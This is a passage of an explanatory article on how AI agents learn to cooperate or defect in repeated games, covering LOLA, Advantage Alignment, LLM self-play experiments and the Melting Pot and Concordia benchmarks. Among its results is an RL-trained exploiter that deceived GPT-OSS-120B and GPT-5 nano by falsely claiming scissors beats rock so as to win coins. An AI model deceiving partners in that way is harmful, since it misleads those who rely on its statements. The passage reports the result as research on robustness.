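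The trade-off therefore holds generally for a single deal in which each owner knows which side its agent will be on. It weakens when an agent must use the same rule in deals that favour different sides. Payments between the players would also help. If A could give B 4 of its 12 points, they would end up with 8 and 7, and both would do better than under the equal deal. They would still have to agree on the size of the payment.

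All this assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, as they did in Stastny and colleagues' experiments. If payoffs are private, a partner can also misstate what a deal is worth to it, and it is much harder to check whether the partner is really trying to maximize the sum of payoffs.

### Why ordinary training leads to defection

A designer can calculate a refusal probability for a game with two deals, but agents in more complex games have to learn when to yield and when to resist. In reinforcement learning, an agent becomes more likely to repeat moves that turn out better than expected. The difference between a move's value and the expected value is called the move's advantage.

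When two agents learn at the same time, each normally treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. Suppose both start the repeated prisoner's dilemma by cooperating at random half the time. With the usual payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 1.5 points a round and defecting earns 3, so both agents learn to defect more often. Cooperating would be worthwhile if the partner rewarded it in later rounds, but a partner that moves at random doesn't. Once both always defect, they are at a Nash equilibrium, so neither has a reason to change back. Sandholm and Crites observed this outcome in experiments in 1996, as Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) recount in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*.

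Language models have often learned cooperative habits before this kind of training begins. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether those habits survive. They trained several small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, rewarding each agent for its own points. All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff started above what greedy play earns and then drifted down to that level.

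One remedy is to reward each agent for the group's total, which produces agents that cooperate well with each other but keep cooperating when a partner exploits them.

### Learning to influence the partner

Opponent shaping takes a different approach. The agent still maximises its own reward, but its training takes into account that the partner's behaviour depends on its own. The first such method was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the adjustable numbers inside the two agents, and $V_1$ the first agent's expected reward. Ordinary learning tries to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. LOLA tries to raise

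$$V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2),$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the change that the partner would make in its next learning step to raise its own reward. If defecting now would teach the partner to defect, LOLA includes that cost. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of adjustable values, so the method is impractical for large language models.

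LOLA doesn't resolve disagreements about fairness. When Stastny and colleagues paired LOLA agents that had trained separately, the agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. But in a game with two efficient outcomes, with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), different training runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

Duque and colleagues developed a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. Let $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ be the two players' advantages in round $t$. Ordinary learning makes a move more likely if $A^1_t$ is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces this number with

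$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k.$$

The sum measures how well the agent has recently done compared with its expectations. The factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to older rounds, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the partner, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Ordinary learning would discourage this move. If the agent's advantage in the one previous round was +2, the new value is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 2.24, so training encourages the move. If it was −2, the new value is −4.24, and training discourages the move more strongly than ordinary learning would. The formula also encourages retaliation that hurts the agent itself. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was −2, a move with an advantage of −1 for the agent and −2 for the partner has a new value of +2.24.

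The method assumes that the partner also tries to maximise its own reward and usually chooses moves that serve this aim. Its formula uses the partner's advantages, so the designer must know the partner's rewards during training, though the finished agent doesn't need them. Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term has no effect when the agents are already at a Nash equilibrium. Constant defection is such an equilibrium, so the method has to influence the agents before they settle into it.

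### Language models trained to resist exploitation

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. In half the training games, the agent played against an older version of itself, which kept it from adapting only to its own latest habits. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers compared groups of games with the same random events, such as the same sequence of item values.

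Each of the three games lasts ten rounds. The first is the prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the moves. In the second, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each agent, and both agents see all the values.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and messages. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, while the other values it at 1. Each sends one message and then states how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their demands. The hands and demands become public before the next round, so each agent can see whether the other lied.

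Each agent averages 50 points a round if the coins always go to the agent that values them more, and 27.5 if both always demand everything and get five coins each. The table compares agents trained the ordinary way ("greedy"), agents that Piche and colleagues rewarded for the combined points ("group-minded") and agents trained with Advantage Alignment.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points per round | Partner's points per round |
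|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Group-minded | Group-minded | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Group-minded | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Group-minded | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy agent paired with a group-minded one earns only 0.7 points more than it would by cooperating, but its partner loses 32.4 points. The exploiter's gain alone therefore understates how vulnerable the group-minded agent is. A greedy agent paired with an Advantage Alignment agent earns 30.0 points, 11.6 fewer than another Advantage Alignment agent would. In that pairing, the Advantage Alignment agent earns only 1.3 points less than it would by being greedy itself.

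Split No-Comm shows the same pattern. Against a player that always demands everything, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 82.0 points and their opponent earned 86.5. Unconditional cooperators earned 68.3 against the same player, which earned 141.7. When the Advantage Alignment agents played each other, they achieved about 86 percent of the highest possible welfare. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two splitting games.

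Piche and colleagues then froze the trained Advantage Alignment agents and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new agents for the highest possible reward against them. This test resembles Timbers and colleagues' use of trained exploiters. The new agents learned to cooperate. The same procedure against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, produced an exploiter after about 50 training steps. One of the exploiter's tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, which GPT-OSS accepted. GPT-5 nano accepted a similar claim, though this result comes from a single training run.

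This is better evidence of robustness than testing against a fixed set of greedy opponents, because the learner could search for weaknesses. It still gives only a lower bound on exploitability, found by a learner with 7 billion parameters.

Advantage Alignment is also unreliable. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight training runs ended at the greedy result, which lowers the averages in the table. If those two runs earned 27.5 points in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46. When Piche and colleagues tried the method on another model, Olmo 3, without adjusting the settings, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. They tested only two-player games, where it is always clear whom to punish.

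The trained agents aren't especially generous, either. They earned more than their group-minded partners in Trust-and-Split, and in Split No-Comm they scored 134 points to an unconditional cooperator's 102.7. Their training rewards them for influencing partners that respond to their behavior, so they have little reason to hold back with a partner that cooperates whatever they do.

These games also avoid the dispute between A and B. Each agent in Trust-and-Split is equally likely to value the coins more, so giving them to the agent who values them more maximises the total and treats both equally in the long run. Agents that learn to reciprocate in such games haven't had to tell apart a greedy partner and one with a different idea of fairness.

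### How agents cope with unfamiliar partners

An agent may learn to cooperate with the partners it trained with but fail to cooperate with others. Melting Pot, an earlier benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents, tests for this. It separates the rules of a game from the "background population" of other players, so researchers can put an agent into a familiar game with partners it has never met.

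Duque and colleagues used one of its games, Commons Harvest, in which seven players pick apples from six bushes. Apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby and never grow back where none are left. Five copies of the trained agent shared the bushes with two exploiters. The score is the five copies' average harvest, scaled so that a random player gets 0 and an exploiter used for comparison gets 1. Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 over two scenarios, and no other method exceeded 0.94. The result comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

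The Concordia Contest applied the same idea to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its first edition, held in 2024. Agents described their intended actions in ordinary language, and a "Game Master" program determined what happened. The five settings were price haggling, a workers' strike, an alliance between villages, friends choosing a pub, and a reality show built from games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

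Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Every agent had to use Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the surrounding program, which handled memory, planning and prompts. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen. In "resident" scenarios, most players were copies of the agent, which tested whether their cooperation survived a few outsiders. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the habits of others. Most of the other players were disposed to cooperate, but some scenarios included players who weren't.

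The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios where agents had to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

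Several teams reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones. Their programs may have relied on details of the practice games, a problem that unseen scenarios can reveal. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced irrelevant text, so the low scores partly reflect the limits of a small model from 2024. The average combines scenarios with cooperative and uncooperative partners, so it doesn't measure how well the agents resisted exploitation.

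Smith and colleagues designed each scenario so that they knew in advance which strategies counted as cooperative. They therefore did not have to compare the players' welfare, but they also excluded normative disagreement from the test. In the game between A and B, a partner who insists on the unequal deal and one who insists on the equal deal could both be cooperating by their own rules. A scoring system based on only one of those rules would count the other partner as a defector.
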